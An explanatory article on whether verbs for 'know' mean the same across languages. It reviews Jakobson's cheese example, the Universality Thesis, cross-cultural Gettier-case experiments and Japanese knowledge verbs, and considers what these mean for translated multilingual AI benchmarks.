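# Whether concepts such as "know" are the same across languages, and what that means for multilingual AI evaluation

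## What does it mean for two languages to share a concept?

Dictionaries pair the English verb "know" with a verb in almost every other language: *savoir* in French, *wissen* in German, *zhīdào* in Mandarin Chinese, *shitte-iru* in Japanese. Over the past two decades or so, philosophers and linguists have studied whether speakers apply these verbs to the same situations, or whether a person can count as knowing something in one language but not in another. The question comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, but it now also matters for testing language models. Developers often translate tests from English, and scores in two languages are comparable only if the questions mean the same thing in both.

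### Words, concepts and extensions

For comparing words, a concept is what a word expresses, and it determines which cases the word correctly applies to. The set of those cases is the word's extension. The extension of "cheese" includes every piece of cheddar, every camembert and every tub of cottage cheese.

The standard Russian translation of "cheese" is *syr*, but the linguist Roman Jakobson pointed out in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959) that the two words do not quite match. *Syr* does not include cottage cheese, which Russians call *tvorog*, and they can ask for *syr* and *tvorog* as two different foods. Standard Russian reserves *syr* for pressed curds made with a ferment.

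Suppose a refrigerator contains only a tub of cottage cheese. "There is cheese in the refrigerator" is true, but the Russian sentence most translators would give for it is false, because *syr* does not include cottage cheese. "Cheese" and *syr* are still translation equivalents, meaning that each is the closest ordinary word for the other. Translation equivalents need not apply to exactly the same things.

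The English thought can still be expressed in Russian. A translator who knows what is in the refrigerator can write *tvorog*. Jakobson held that any language can convey any experience, using borrowed words, new words or paraphrase where needed. For example, speakers of Chukchi, in northeastern Siberia, rendered "screw" as "rotating nail" and "steel" as "hard iron". But languages differ in which concepts have their own ordinary word, and the answer to a question asked in ordinary words depends on which concepts those words express.

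Psychologists often use "concept" more broadly, for a unit of knowledge in memory that people think with, whether or not they have a word for it. Malt, Gennari and colleagues, in *Where are the Concepts?*, argue that single words are a poor guide to these concepts. They cite experiments in which speakers of three languages largely agreed on how similar various household containers were, but grouped them under names quite differently. They accept that words do reveal concepts in the narrower sense of the knowledge attached to a word. If "bottle" and the Spanish *botella* apply to somewhat different objects, English and Spanish speakers have learned somewhat different concepts in this sense. The same would be true if two languages' verbs for "know" applied to different cases, but that wouldn't show whether the speakers also think differently about other people's minds when no word is involved.

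### Knowing that and knowing how

The English verb "know" has several uses. "Ana knows that it is raining" attributes propositional knowledge, or knowledge that something is the case. "Ana knows how to swim" attributes knowledge-how, and "Ana knows Mary" attributes acquaintance with a person. In *Cross-Linguistic Studies in Epistemology*, Fassio and Gao observe that *savoir*, *wissen* and *zhīdào* fit the sentence about rain but cannot express acquaintance with Mary, so "know" applies more widely than any of them. A defender of shared concepts can reply that "know" is ambiguous and that each of its meanings has its own counterpart in other languages, such as *savoir* and *wissen* for facts and *connaître* and *kennen* for people. Fassio and Gao doubt that this removes every difference, but the reply does provide a rule for fair comparison, which is to compare sentences about knowing that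 something is so with others of the same kind.

Philosophers have long disputed whether knowledge-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. In *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Linguistic Variance*, the philosopher Masaharu Mizumoto notes that knowing how to spell a word reduces fairly easily to knowing facts about the order of its letters. Swimming seems to require an ability that no list of facts supplies, and English and Japanese speakers differ about "knows how to" when it is applied to physical skills like this.

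A knowledge attribution is a judgment or statement that someone knows something. Researchers usually collect these judgments by giving people a short story about a character, called a vignette, and asking whether the character knows a particular thing.

### The Universality Thesis

From the mid-twentieth century, many English-speaking philosophers investigated knowledge by examining how people use the word "know". In *Manifesto*, which opens the volume *Epistemology for the Rest of the World*, Stich and Mizumoto (2018) asked what justifies this method when nearly all the sentences examined are English. English is one of about 6,000 languages and the native language of less than 6% of the world's population, and it did not exist when the ancient Greeks began Western epistemology. Philosophers could learn what knowledge is in general from the use of one English verb only if there were some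 reason to give that verb a special place.

One possible reason is that English is not special, because the corresponding words in other languages behave the same way. Stich and Mizumoto named this claim the Universality Thesis. English-speaking epistemologists have studied the properties of "know" in sentences of the form "S knows that p" and in related expressions. According to the thesis, the standard translations of these expressions share those properties "in most or all languages". If so, working in English is only a convenience.

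Two of the properties are especially important. Most philosophers take "know" to be factive, meaning that a person can know that it is raining only if it is raining. Most also deny that someone has knowledge in a Gettier case, where the person has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck. Stich and Mizumoto treat both properties as tests of whether two words express the same concept. A verb that is not factive differs in meaning from one that is. They also agree with the philosopher Frank Jackson that a speaker who fully understands a Gettier case but gives a different verdict has a different concept of knowledge.

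This standard is strict, and much of the disagreement about the thesis depends on it. The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard hold that every language has a word for a basic concept KNOW. Stich and Mizumoto answer that the evidence for this does not show what an epistemologist working in English needs, which is that the words are factive and that their speakers share the usual verdicts on Gettier cases. But the standard also has a drawback, since it would assign different concepts to English speakers who use the same word but disagree about these cases. Stich and Mizumoto themselves mention evidence that some English speakers do not share the philosophers' verdicts. To show a difference between languages, an experiment therefore has to show that verdicts vary by language, beyond the variation among speakers of each one.

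Another defence of the focus on English is that whatever English expresses can be translated. The philosopher Jerrold Katz held that every natural language has a sentence for every proposition. Stich and Mizumoto doubt that this would help, since Katz allowed that a language might lack words its speakers could add later. If Japanese had no sentence with the same truth conditions as "S knows that p", its speakers could coin a word for the English concept, but their ordinary verbs would still express something else.

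Stich and Mizumoto wrote that nobody yet knew whether the Universality Thesis was true, but that they suspected it was false. If it is false, they suggested, philosophers might accept a separate epistemology for each language, stop using linguistic evidence about knowledge, or try to build a single epistemology out of many languages. They admitted that they did not see how to do the last of these.

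In *Hongladarom Reviews Epistemology for the Rest of the World*, the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom (2019) recalls translating Gettier's paper into Thai to try to understand it when he was a graduate student in Indiana in the 1980s. The scenario still seemed strange to him in Thai, and he wondered whether the character did know after all. However, he adds that English speakers new to philosophy would probably have the same trouble, and he is sceptical that research on words can settle what knowledge is. He points out that moral philosophers argue about what is good without surveying the translations of "good".

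That is a serious objection to conclusions about the nature of knowledge, but it matters much less when the issue is whether an answer to a test question is correct. The correct answer to a question in Japanese depends on what the Japanese words mean, whatever philosophers decide about knowledge.

### How a language model is tested

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with an answer key. A program gives each one to the model and compares the replies with the key, and the score is usually the percentage of correct replies. This works well for multiple-choice questions and arithmetic, but longer answers need a judge, either a person or another language model with grading instructions. An automated judge also needs checking. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), human reviewers checked how OpenAI's GPT-5 had judged answers to questions about images.

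Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* that many answer keys also rest on human judgment. This makes no difference in arithmetic, where the answer is the same whoever works it out. But if the answer to a test item depended on whether a character knows something, the key would record how speakers of one language use a particular verb.

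Evaluators commonly cover more languages by translating a test and its answer key, usually from English. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), which tracks model performance across languages, uses English question-answering and mathematics tests translated by people or software. Its developers prefer human translations where both exist, and consider machine translation inferior but workable for a language that would otherwise have no test. Reports on the most advanced models draw their multilingual results from a handful of popular benchmarks, including MGSM for mathematics and MMMLU for general knowledge. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) argues that these benchmarks measure reasoning and factual recall more than command of a language.

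A translated benchmark keeps the original answer key. If option B was correct in English, it is scored as correct in Swahili, unless someone checks the item again with Swahili speakers.

### Why a model's answers differ between languages

Test scores and refusals of harmful requests both vary with the language of the prompt. The example of the refrigerator with a tub of cottage cheese helps separate the possible reasons. Suppose someone describes the refrigerator to a model and asks in English and in Russian whether it contains cheese, and the model answers "yes" in English and "no" in Russian.

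The model may have a weak command of Russian and misread the description. Models learn from text, and some languages have far more of it than others. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues cite a May 2024 count in which English accounted for 50.5% of websites and Japanese, in fourth place, for 4.7%. Researchers call a language with little digital text for training a low-resource language. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) compared how well Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, translates 115 languages with how well it answers reading-comprehension questions in them. Languages with higher translation scores usually had higher comprehension scores too (the correlation was 0.94, where 1 is the maximum). Weak command of a language would produce a pattern like this, but the correlation doesn't rule out other causes of low scores.

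Alternatively, the translation may be bad. For example, the translator may have written *maslo*, which means butter. Even careful translators can run into problems, because grammar can force them to add information. To translate Jakobson's example "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator has to indicate whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed, which the English leaves open. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared benchmark scores with the votes of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two models. For Chinese, the votes had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on CMMLU, a test written in Chinese, and of 0.47 and 0.49 with scores on translated versions of the English test MMLU. CMMLU also asks different questions, so the gap could reflect poor translation, content that suits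 Chinese users badly, or both.

Local facts or values can differ too. "Which cheese do people eat for breakfast?" has different true answers in Leeds and Kazan, and a model may infer the place from the language of the question. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of asking which sport is most popular. Similarly, a model may answer questions about manners and morals by the standards of the community it assumes the reader belongs to. The answers no longer conflict once the question names the place or the standard.

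Finally, "no" may be the correct answer in Russian, because cottage cheese is not *syr*. Mizumoto and colleagues call opposite verdicts on the same case "cross-linguistic disagreements" when they arise only because the words of two languages differ in meaning. The usual checks on translation are likely to miss these disagreements. One such check is back-translation, in which a person or a program translates the text back and someone compares the result with the original. *Lost in Translation* relied on it for 24 languages, because graders with expertise in all of them were hard to find. "Cheese" would pass, since it becomes *syr* and returns as "cheese". Mizumoto and colleagues back-translated "knows how to" in English and Japanese with the translation service DeepL and ChatGPT-4o, repeating each translation five times. The main constructions came back intact, apart from minor deviations.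 The researchers conclude that the correct translation of a true sentence can be false, though they allow that a translator who tailored the wording to a particular situation might preserve the truth.

Weak command of a language, mistranslation and local differences would no longer produce conflicting answers if the model were fluent in both languages and the standard translation were perfect, including the place and standard it refers to. A difference between concepts still would, because a model that applied each word correctly would give opposite answers.

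## Do people across languages deny knowledge in the same cases?

Most of the best-known experiments on this question use Gettier cases. In one, which researchers have put to people in more than 20 countries, Paul Jones is worried because it is ten in the evening and his wife Mary, who usually gets home from work by six, has not arrived. He starts ringing hospitals, and someone at University Hospital tells him that a Mary Jones came in that evening with serious but not life-threatening injuries from a car crash. He drives there and finds that the patient is a different woman with the same name. His wife is in fact at Metropolitan Hospital, where doctors are treating her for a heart attack she had as she was leaving work. When Paul set off, did he know that his wife was in hospital?

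Paul's belief was true, and the phone call gave him a good reason for it. On one traditional account, knowledge requires only a true and justified belief. The philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith hears from the company's president that Jones will get it, and he counts ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. He had good reasons for his conclusion, but it was true only by coincidence. Most philosophers agree that Smith did not know it, and they say the same about Paul.

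A Gettier case can therefore distinguish between two meanings a verb might have. If a language's usual translation of "know" means only "believe truly and with good reason", its speakers should say that Paul knew. If it works as philosophers think "know" does, they should say that he didn't.

### The first report of a difference

In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that people's judgments about knowledge depend on their cultural background. They gave people at Rutgers University in New Jersey a Gettier case and several other stories, and asked whether the character knew something or only believed it. In the Gettier case, most participants with Western backgrounds agreed with philosophers that the character only believed it. Most of those with East Asian or South Asian backgrounds said the character knew, as Machery,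 Stich and colleagues recount in *Gettier Was Framed!* (2018).

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich argued that philosophers should not treat judgments about knowledge as evidence of what knowledge is if those judgments depend on something as arbitrary as a person's ethnicity. In *Cross-cultural Convergence of Knowledge Attribution in East Asia and the US*, Kim and Yuan compare a theory of knowledge based only on Western judgments to an anthropologist's report on Western table manners.

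The finding attracted hundreds of citations, but three independent teams, led by Jennifer Nagel, by Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, and by Hamid Seyedsayamdost, repeated parts of the study between 2013 and 2015, and none of them found the reported differences between groups. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, point out that the original study had too few participants and no control conditions, meaning versions of the story in which the character plainly does know. Without a control, researchers can't tell whether a person who denies knowledge in the Gettier case is reacting to the luck or is reluctant to say that anyone knows anything. Hall and colleagues add that the later cross-cultural studies also lacked closely matched controls, so their failure to find a difference was not decisive either.

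There were also theoretical reasons to expect agreement. Nagel argued that the ability to tell what other people know is part of a basic and perhaps innate human capacity for understanding minds. Michael Hannon argued that every community needs a word with roughly the same function as "know", for example to identify people whose information others can rely on. But neither argument requires the words to match in every detail, so they could still differ in how they apply to Gettier cases, which seldom come up in ordinary life.

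The Rutgers study was also limited because participants answered in English, so its results concerned how people from different backgrounds use one English verb. Even if a difference had survived replication, it would not have shown that *zhīdào* or *jānā*, the usual Bengali verb, differs in meaning from "know". Testing that requires asking people in their own languages.

### Four languages and two questions

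Machery and colleagues did this in the United States, Brazil, Japan and India, with stories in English, Portuguese, Japanese and Bengali. They kept 350 of 520 participants, after excluding those who misunderstood a story or thought a character's belief was unjustified. The second exclusion matters because someone who thinks Paul had no good reason for his belief can deny that he knew even if luck plays no part in their judgment.

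Each participant answered two questions about whether Paul knew. The first was a plain question with the answers "yes, he knows" and "no, he doesn't know". The second asked them to choose between saying that Paul knows and saying that he feels he knows but doesn't actually know. The researchers added the second question because people sometimes use "know" to describe how things seem to someone, as when a disappointed fan says "I just knew we were going to win". A participant who meant only that Paul felt sure could say so in the second question but not in the first.

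| Country and language | Participants | Denied knowledge, plain question | Denied knowledge, contrast question |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 92 | 72.8% | 85.9% |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 47 | 85.1% | 95.7% |
| Japan, Japanese | 142 | 78.2% | 89.4% |
| India, Bengali | 69 | 36.2% | 88.4% |

On the contrast question, at least 85% of each group denied that Paul knew. On the plain question, nearly two-thirds of the Bengali speakers said that he did know, unlike the other three groups, who mostly said that he did not. Machery and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the Bengali verb, which does not always preserve the distinction between knowing and believing. They suggest that the verb may express two concepts, one close to English "know" and the other to "believe", and that the contrast question brings out the first.

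If that is right, Bengali can express the philosophers' concept, but a sentence with the ordinary verb doesn't always express it. The result would then support the Universality Thesis on one reading of the verb and count against it on the other. The study also lacked a control story in which Paul plainly knew that his wife was in hospital, so it can't show how much more readily Bengali speakers would have used the verb in an ordinary case.

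Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman objected that an earlier version of the contrast question, which Nagel and her colleagues had used, biased people towards denying knowledge. The phrase "doesn't actually know" does hint that something is wrong, but it doesn't always lead people to deny knowledge. The same participants also read about Wanda, who glances at a station clock that shows 4:15. The clock stopped two days ago, but by chance it is 4:15 when she looks. Between 47% and 57% of each group denied knowledge on the contrast question in this case, far below the rates for Paul.

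Wanda's story had come after one about a woman who mistakes a fake diamond for a real one, so the order of the stories might have affected the answers. Machery and colleagues tested this on 298 people in the United States. Reading about the fake diamond first lowered the share who denied knowledge on the plain question from 61.5% to 49.7%. But the choice of story had a far larger effect: 76.4% denied that Paul knew, and only 35.3% denied that Wanda did. These people were all answering the same question in English, yet the 41-point gap between the two stories is a little larger than the gap between Americans and Bengali speakers in their answers about Paul.

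The researchers offer several possible explanations. One is that Paul relied on what someone told him, which people are used to finding out is false, while Wanda relied on her own eyes. Another is that Paul's mistake about which hospital his wife is in may be more noticeable than Wanda's mistaken belief that the clock is working. Whichever explanation is right, two languages that seem to match on one Gettier case might not match on another.

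### Seventeen languages

In a larger study, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues gave Paul's story to 2,838 people at 24 sites in 23 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. They analysed the answers of 2,230 of them, in 17 languages. They had earlier concluded from four countries that people everywhere share a core way of thinking about knowledge, but they said this might have been premature because all four were large industrial societies with market economies. The new study included a group of Nasa people in Colombia, to whom the researchers read the survey aloud.

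On the contrast question, a clear majority of participants, about 70% to 90%, denied knowledge at 23 of the 24 sites. Roughly three-quarters of the Nasa participants did so. The exception was a sample of 21 Bedouins in Israel, the smallest of any site, and Machery and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from it until someone repeats the survey.

The plain question produced no such agreement. In France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon, and among the Bedouins, significantly fewer than half of the participants denied that Paul knew. In Portugal, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, China and South Korea, significantly more than half did. The results in Mexico and Hong Kong were borderline significant, and at most of the remaining sites the answers were too evenly split to show a clear majority. Machery and colleagues found no geographical or linguistic pattern. They conclude that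 people often use "know" and its translations in ways that do not fit the philosophers' view, even where they agree with the philosophers on the contrast question.

The meanings of verbs can't easily explain all this variation. Participants in Lebanon took the survey in English and leaned towards saying that Paul knew, while British and American participants, who read the same verb, leaned the other way. Arabic or French may have influenced how the Lebanese participants used "know", or those participants may have differed from the others in education or interests. Comparing sites can't separate these possibilities, whether they use the same language or different ones.

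The samples did differ in ways that could matter. Some sites surveyed only students and others none, and some paid participants while others relied on volunteers. Individual traits also predicted the answers. Everyone took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. People who solved all three had two to three times the odds of denying that Paul knew, compared with people who solved none. Conscientious people were less likely to deny it, and gender made no difference. If one site happened to attract more people who are good at these puzzles, its rate of denial would rise for a reason unrelated to its language.

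### Three stories with matched controls

Hall and colleagues ran the largest test across sites so far, and designed it to include the missing controls. It was a registered replication, meaning that a journal reviewed and provisionally accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. They wanted to check a 2015 finding by John Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw that people attribute knowledge as readily in one kind of Gettier case as in an ordinary case. The 2015 experiment had only 135 participants divided among three conditions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

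In this kind of case, the character identifies a genuine object surrounded by convincing fakes or lookalikes. Darrel, an ecologist, correctly identifies a red speckled ground squirrel, but nearly all the animals around it belong to another, almost identical species. Gerald picks out a real building among fakes, and Emma a real diamond. Each story has three versions that differ as little as possible. In the standard version, the lookalikes pose no threat of a mistake. In the Gettier version, the lookalikes are there, but the character happens to pick the real thing. In the third, the character mistakes a fake for the real thing.

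Student-led teams collected answers at 37 sites in 19 countries and territories, in 12 languages. The paper gives the number of participants in the analysis as 4,826 in its method section and 4,724 in its abstract. Each person read all three stories, each in a different condition, and the pairings varied between people. One person might read about Darrel in the Gettier version, Gerald in the standard one and Emma in the version where she is wrong. After each story, they marked a scale from "believes" to "knows". Most marks fell near either end, so the researchers sorted them into two groups and dropped the few in the middle.

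| Story | Attributed knowledge, standard version | Attributed knowledge, Gettier version | Attributed knowledge, character wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel (squirrel) | 71.3% | 60.0% | 23.2% |
| Gerald (building) | 63.2% | 50.4% | 20.4% |
| Emma (diamond) | 34.8% | 17.9% | 10.4% |
| All three | 56.6% | 42.7% | 17.9% |

Participants attributed knowledge more often in the standard version of every story. Hall and colleagues report that people were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the standard case, but this figure is an odds ratio. It is the ratio of "knows" to "believes" answers in the standard condition, divided by the same ratio in the other condition. The percentage who chose "knows" was only about 1.3 times as high (56.6% compared with 42.7%). The original experiment found an odds ratio of 2.00, but it had too few participants to rule out that there was no effect.

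The table also shows that answers depend heavily on the story. Participants credited Darrel with knowledge in the Gettier version far more often than they credited Emma in the standard one. Hall and colleagues suggest that expertise may explain part of this, because Darrel is an ecologist, while Emma can't tell a diamond from a fake in any version of her story. Some members of the project ran a separate experiment in which participants were more willing to attribute knowledge to experts than to novices. Familiarity may matter too, since most people have been shopping and can think of ways Emma might have checked.

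All three stories also differ from Paul's in an important way. Darrel is looking directly at the squirrel that makes his belief true, whereas the information that persuaded Paul was about somebody else's wife, so it is not surprising that more people said Darrel knew. Hall and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to other kinds of Gettier case.

Seeing three stories in a row could have influenced people's answers, and a more general objection is that showing each participant many vignettes shrinks real differences. Hall and colleagues therefore separately analyzed the 2,538 people who read about Darrel first. Of these, 72% attributed knowledge in the standard version and 59% in the Gettier version, almost the same as in the full results.

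The evidence about regions is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The estimated variation between sites was close to zero, which Hall and colleagues take as a sign that the results were consistent. But the main analysis only allowed sites to differ in how readily people attributed knowledge overall. It did not allow the gap between the standard and Gettier versions to vary by site, and variation in that gap would show whether luck counts more at some sites than at others.

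Nearly half of the participants answered in English and about a third were in the United States, but only 89, all in Taiwan, answered in an East Asian language. With 89 answers in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between two percentages is about 15 points either way. Since the average gap was 14 points, the Taiwanese answers alone could hardly distinguish an effect of average size from no effect. The analysis also excluded almost half of the 9,440 people who completed the survey, mostly because they had answered a question about the facts of a story incorrectly, though less strict criteria gave a similar pattern.

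### Lotteries, side effects and stakes

Gettier cases are only one place where two verbs might differ. Kim and Yuan translated three American experiments into Korean and Mandarin Chinese to see whether odd features of how English speakers use "know" also appeared in those languages. They reasoned that if even these features were shared, the underlying concepts would probably have a lot in common.

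The first, which Ori Friedman and John Turri devised, compares statistical evidence with what a person sees. In one story, Abigail sees a man with a lottery ticket and tells her son that it is a losing ticket. In two others, she sees a striped animal, at a zoo or on a farm, and tells her son that it is a zebra, although he suggests that it might be a painted mule. She is right in all three stories. Only 11% of the Americans said that she knew the ticket would lose, even though it was overwhelmingly likely to, while 78% said that she knew the animal at the zoo was a zebra and 73% said the same about the one on the farm.

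Kim and Yuan found the same contrast among 210 people in South Korea and 78 in Taiwan. In Taiwan, only one participant attributed knowledge in the lottery story. However, fewer than half of the Koreans said Abigail knew the animal on the farm was a zebra, whereas most Americans and Taiwanese said she did. Only about 70 Koreans read that version, and their answers did not differ significantly from those about the zoo, so the discrepancy may be due to chance.

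The Korean results raise a similar question to the Bengali ones. The usual verb, given in the survey as *algo*, most often means "know" but can also mean "believe", without implying that the belief is true. Kim and Yuan argue that their participants must have read it as "know", because the other answer was that Abigail only believed it, and a choice between believing and only believing would make little sense. This is a good reason to trust the experiment, but it also means that the wording of the answers settled which meaning participants had in mind. People reading a sentence on its own would not have those answers to guide them.

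The second experiment was about side effects. In one story, Sam pumps water to local farms and ignores a radio report that a chemical in it may affect the crops. The report is wrong about the chemical, but the crops die anyway because of a fungus inside his pump. In another version, the crops thrive because of the fungus. Buckwalter had found that Americans were more willing to say that Sam knew what would happen when the outcome was bad. *Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution*, an earlier draft of the East Asian paper, reports results from 753 people in Korea and 840 in China. The effect appeared in all three stories in Korea, but in China it was clear only in one about a mayor. In Sam's story, the difference in China was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and in the third story there was almost no difference. The Chinese data therefore only partly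 match the American result, although the draft presents them as support for universality.

Researchers have also tested whether knowledge depends on the stakes, meaning how bad it would be to be wrong. Some philosophers hold that the same evidence can be enough for knowledge when the stakes are low but not when they are high. For example, a person who remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays might know this if she only wants to avoid a queue, but not if she will lose her house unless she pays in a cheque that Saturday. In 2019, David Rose and colleagues reported that the stakes did not affect whether ordinary speakers at 19 sites in 16 countries attributed knowledge.

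How researchers ask the question is critical. In an evidence-fixed prompt, participants read about a character with a certain amount of evidence and say whether the character knows. The stakes for the character are high in the version some participants read and low in the version others read. An evidence-seeking prompt leaves the amount of evidence open, and participants say how much the character would need in order to know. For example, they might say how many times a student must proofread an essay before he knows it has no errors, when the stakes are either a minor grade or his whole future.

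In a 2025 paper in the philosophy journal *Noûs*, Porter and colleagues used both types of prompt with 17 populations speaking 14 languages. They found no sign of a stakes effect with the evidence-fixed prompt, but with the evidence-seeking prompt, people asked for more evidence when more was at stake.

One explanation is that the two prompts measure different things. Someone who says the anxious student should proofread five times may be advising him on how careful to be, or predicting how long he will take to make up his mind. Either would raise the number without changing what it takes to know. A defender of the stakes view could reply that the evidence-fixed prompt is less sensitive, because participants may pay little attention to stakes that are only in the background. The cross-cultural results don't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that the discrepancy isn't peculiar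 to English. They also give researchers a reason to compare languages only when the form of the question is the same.

### Same direction, different rates

In most of these experiments, speakers of different languages all attribute knowledge less often when a belief is true by luck, and less often when it is based on statistics than when it is based on eyesight. Does this show that their words for "know" express the same concept?

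A shared direction is evidence that luck counts against knowledge in the languages where researchers have measured the effect with adequate samples. If a verb meant only "believe truly and with good reason", adding lookalikes to Darrel's surroundings should not affect whether people apply it to him, as long as they still think his belief reasonable. In the experiment by Hall and colleagues, people overwhelmingly thought it reasonable, but the lookalikes still made a difference.

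But two words can shift in the same direction and still apply to different things. Suppose researchers asked English speakers whether cheddar and cottage cheese are cheese, and Russian speakers whether they are *syr*. Both groups would probably say yes to cheddar more often than to cottage cheese, yet most English speakers would accept cottage cheese and most Russian speakers would reject it. To see this, the researchers would have to compare the two groups' answers about cottage cheese, not just the difference between the two foods.

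Answers about individual Gettier cases differ between languages, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the meanings of the words. A rate such as 43% means people in the same group disagreed. Those who attributed knowledge may have had a broader concept than those who denied it, or they may have had the same concept as them but missed something in the story. Machery and colleagues favour the second explanation for Paul's case. They compare the case to the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell", which sounds ungrammatical to most English speakers until they notice that "raced" can describe a horse that somebody raced. On this view, saying that Paul knew is a similar mistake, which explains why people who do well on the reflection puzzles make it less often.

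If the answer that Paul knew was a slip, rates could differ between languages just because some samples contained more careful readers. But a researcher who can dismiss every unwelcome answer as a slip can no longer discover that a language has a different concept. This explanation would be more convincing if the people who said that Paul knew changed their minds after rethinking the story, which the survey did not test.

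Comparing each Gettier case with its own control removes some of the variation in rates. Hall and colleagues did this and found that people attributed knowledge about 75% as often in the Gettier versions as in the standard ones. The same calculation for each story gives 84% for Darrel and 51% for Emma. So the weight people give to luck varies widely between stories, even with all the languages combined. To attribute a difference between two languages to their verbs, a researcher would need to find it in several stories, with matched controls, the same wording and similar participants. None of the Gettier studies described here meets all of these conditions for a large number of languages.

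Machery and colleagues think the standard translations of "know" pick out something more demanding than justified true belief, but that this does not show the concept of knowledge is universal, because people in different cultures may still think of it differently. Stich and Mizumoto's strict standard requires the same verdicts on Gettier cases. By that standard, the results support the Universality Thesis less than their shared direction suggests, because answers to the contrast question were nearly the same everywhere but answers to the plain question varied more.

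Test items usually ask the plain question of whether someone knows something. If an item told Paul's story and asked whether he knew, most of the American participants would have marked "no" as correct and most of the Bengali speakers "yes", although nearly nine out of ten in each group agreed that he did not "actually know".

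## Does every language have a word that means "know"?

The linguists Wierzbicka and Goddard believe that every language has a word that means "know". The research programme they lead, the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM), looks for the simplest meanings that people can put into words. They hold that every language has a word for each of these meanings, including KNOW. The capitals distinguish the proposed shared meaning from the English verb.

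### Reducing words to simpler ones

A dictionary might define "know" as "be aware of" and "aware" as "knowing about", which wouldn't help a reader who understood neither. NSM researchers avoid such circles by explaining each word only in simpler terms. They explain those terms in the same way until they reach meanings that no paraphrase makes simpler. If other languages also have words for such a meaning, they call it a semantic prime. Fassio and Gao report that the programme has identified 65 primes so far, including THINK, SEE, HEAR, TRUE and MAYBE. The primes also seem to combine in the same ways in every language, so researchers can use them as a miniature language for writing definitions.

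Wierzbicka and Goddard hold that every language has equivalents of four basic patterns for KNOW: "I know", "someone knows it", "someone knows something" and "someone knows something about something". The NSM Approach programme's index of studies, *Browsing results for KNOW*, includes fieldwork on indigenous languages such as East Cree, Arrernte and Maori, and replies to disputed claims about Dalabon, in northern Australia, and Pirahã, in the Brazilian Amazon. Wierzbicka argues in *I KNOW* that philosophers need this kind of linguistic research to complement their own accounts of knowledge. Nobody has examined every language in this way, so the claim that every language has these patterns is a generalisation from those that linguists have studied.

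The four patterns don't include "S knows that p", the sentence that interests philosophers most. Wierzbicka and Goddard find such sentences in most languages but treat them as compounds. They break down "I know that he did it" into "it is like this: he did it" and "I know it". The same analysis would turn "Paul knows that his wife is in hospital" into "it is like this: his wife is in hospital" and "Paul knows it". In the story about Paul Jones, who was right only by luck, the first part is true and people disagree about the second. The analysis can't settle that disagreement, because KNOW has no further definition.

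A linguist can therefore establish that a language has a simple word for knowing without finding out how its speakers would judge Paul, which is one reason the programme's evidence did not persuade Stich and Mizumoto. They add that their other test, factivity, is hard to apply even to English. The philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued that "know" is not factive. Stich and Mizumoto take no side on this, but if philosophers still disagree about a verb as closely studied as "know", a field linguist's word list will not settle whether Pirahã has a factive word for knowing.

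The programme does not treat the other parts of the traditional definition of knowledge as universal. Wierzbicka warns that "justified true belief" need not be universal just because KNOW is, since many languages have no exact equivalent of "justified" or "belief". Mandarin translations of epistemology books often use a newly coined word, *quèzhèng*, for "justification". The philosopher Takashi Iida argues that *shinjiru*, the usual Japanese translation of "believe", sounds strange for everyday beliefs because it suggests deep conviction.

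These gaps could distort surveys that ask whether a character "knows" something or "only believes" it. If the translation of "believes" sounds too solemn for a belief about a squirrel, participants may choose "knows" for that reason alone. Researchers might then conclude that the languages' verbs for knowing differ, when the difference is in their verbs for believing.

### Two Japanese verbs

Japanese has two everyday verbs for knowing that something is so, *shiru* and *wakaru*. To describe what someone knows at a particular time, speakers usually say *shitte-iru* or *wakatte-iru*. A translator translating "Does Hana know that the train has left?" into Japanese can use either.

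Mizumoto glosses *shitte-iru* as knowing from information and memory, and *wakatte-iru* as knowing from perception and understanding, though he says this is not a standard account. On these glosses, *shitte-iru* would suit a passenger who remembers from the timetable that the last train leaves at 11.40, while *wakatte-iru* would suit one who sees the train pulling away and realises she has missed it.

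For a 2018 chapter, Mizumoto collected speakers' judgments about both verbs as used for propositional knowledge, and compared them with judgments about English "know". He found that people use the two verbs in radically different ways in some cases that matter to philosophers, though not in Gettier cases. As Hongladarom describes the result, speakers use *shiru* without regard to practical concerns, whereas *wakaru* is sensitive to practical abilities. If so, speakers might use *shiru*, but not *wakaru*, to describe a driver who can repeat a warning that the road is icy but drives as if it were dry.

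So two verbs can give similar results in Gettier cases and still differ in other cases. Similar Gettier results for English and Portuguese, for example, don't show that "know" and its Portuguese translation apply to the same cases.

The comparison with English surprised Mizumoto. He wrote in his grant's *2016 Fiscal Year Research-status Report*, on the Japanese grant database KAKEN, that *wakatte-iru* had turned out to be closer to "know" than *shitte-iru* was. Both are verbs for knowing, but bilingual speakers would commonly offer *shitte-iru* first as the translation of "know". He concluded that the world's verbs for knowing express several different concepts.

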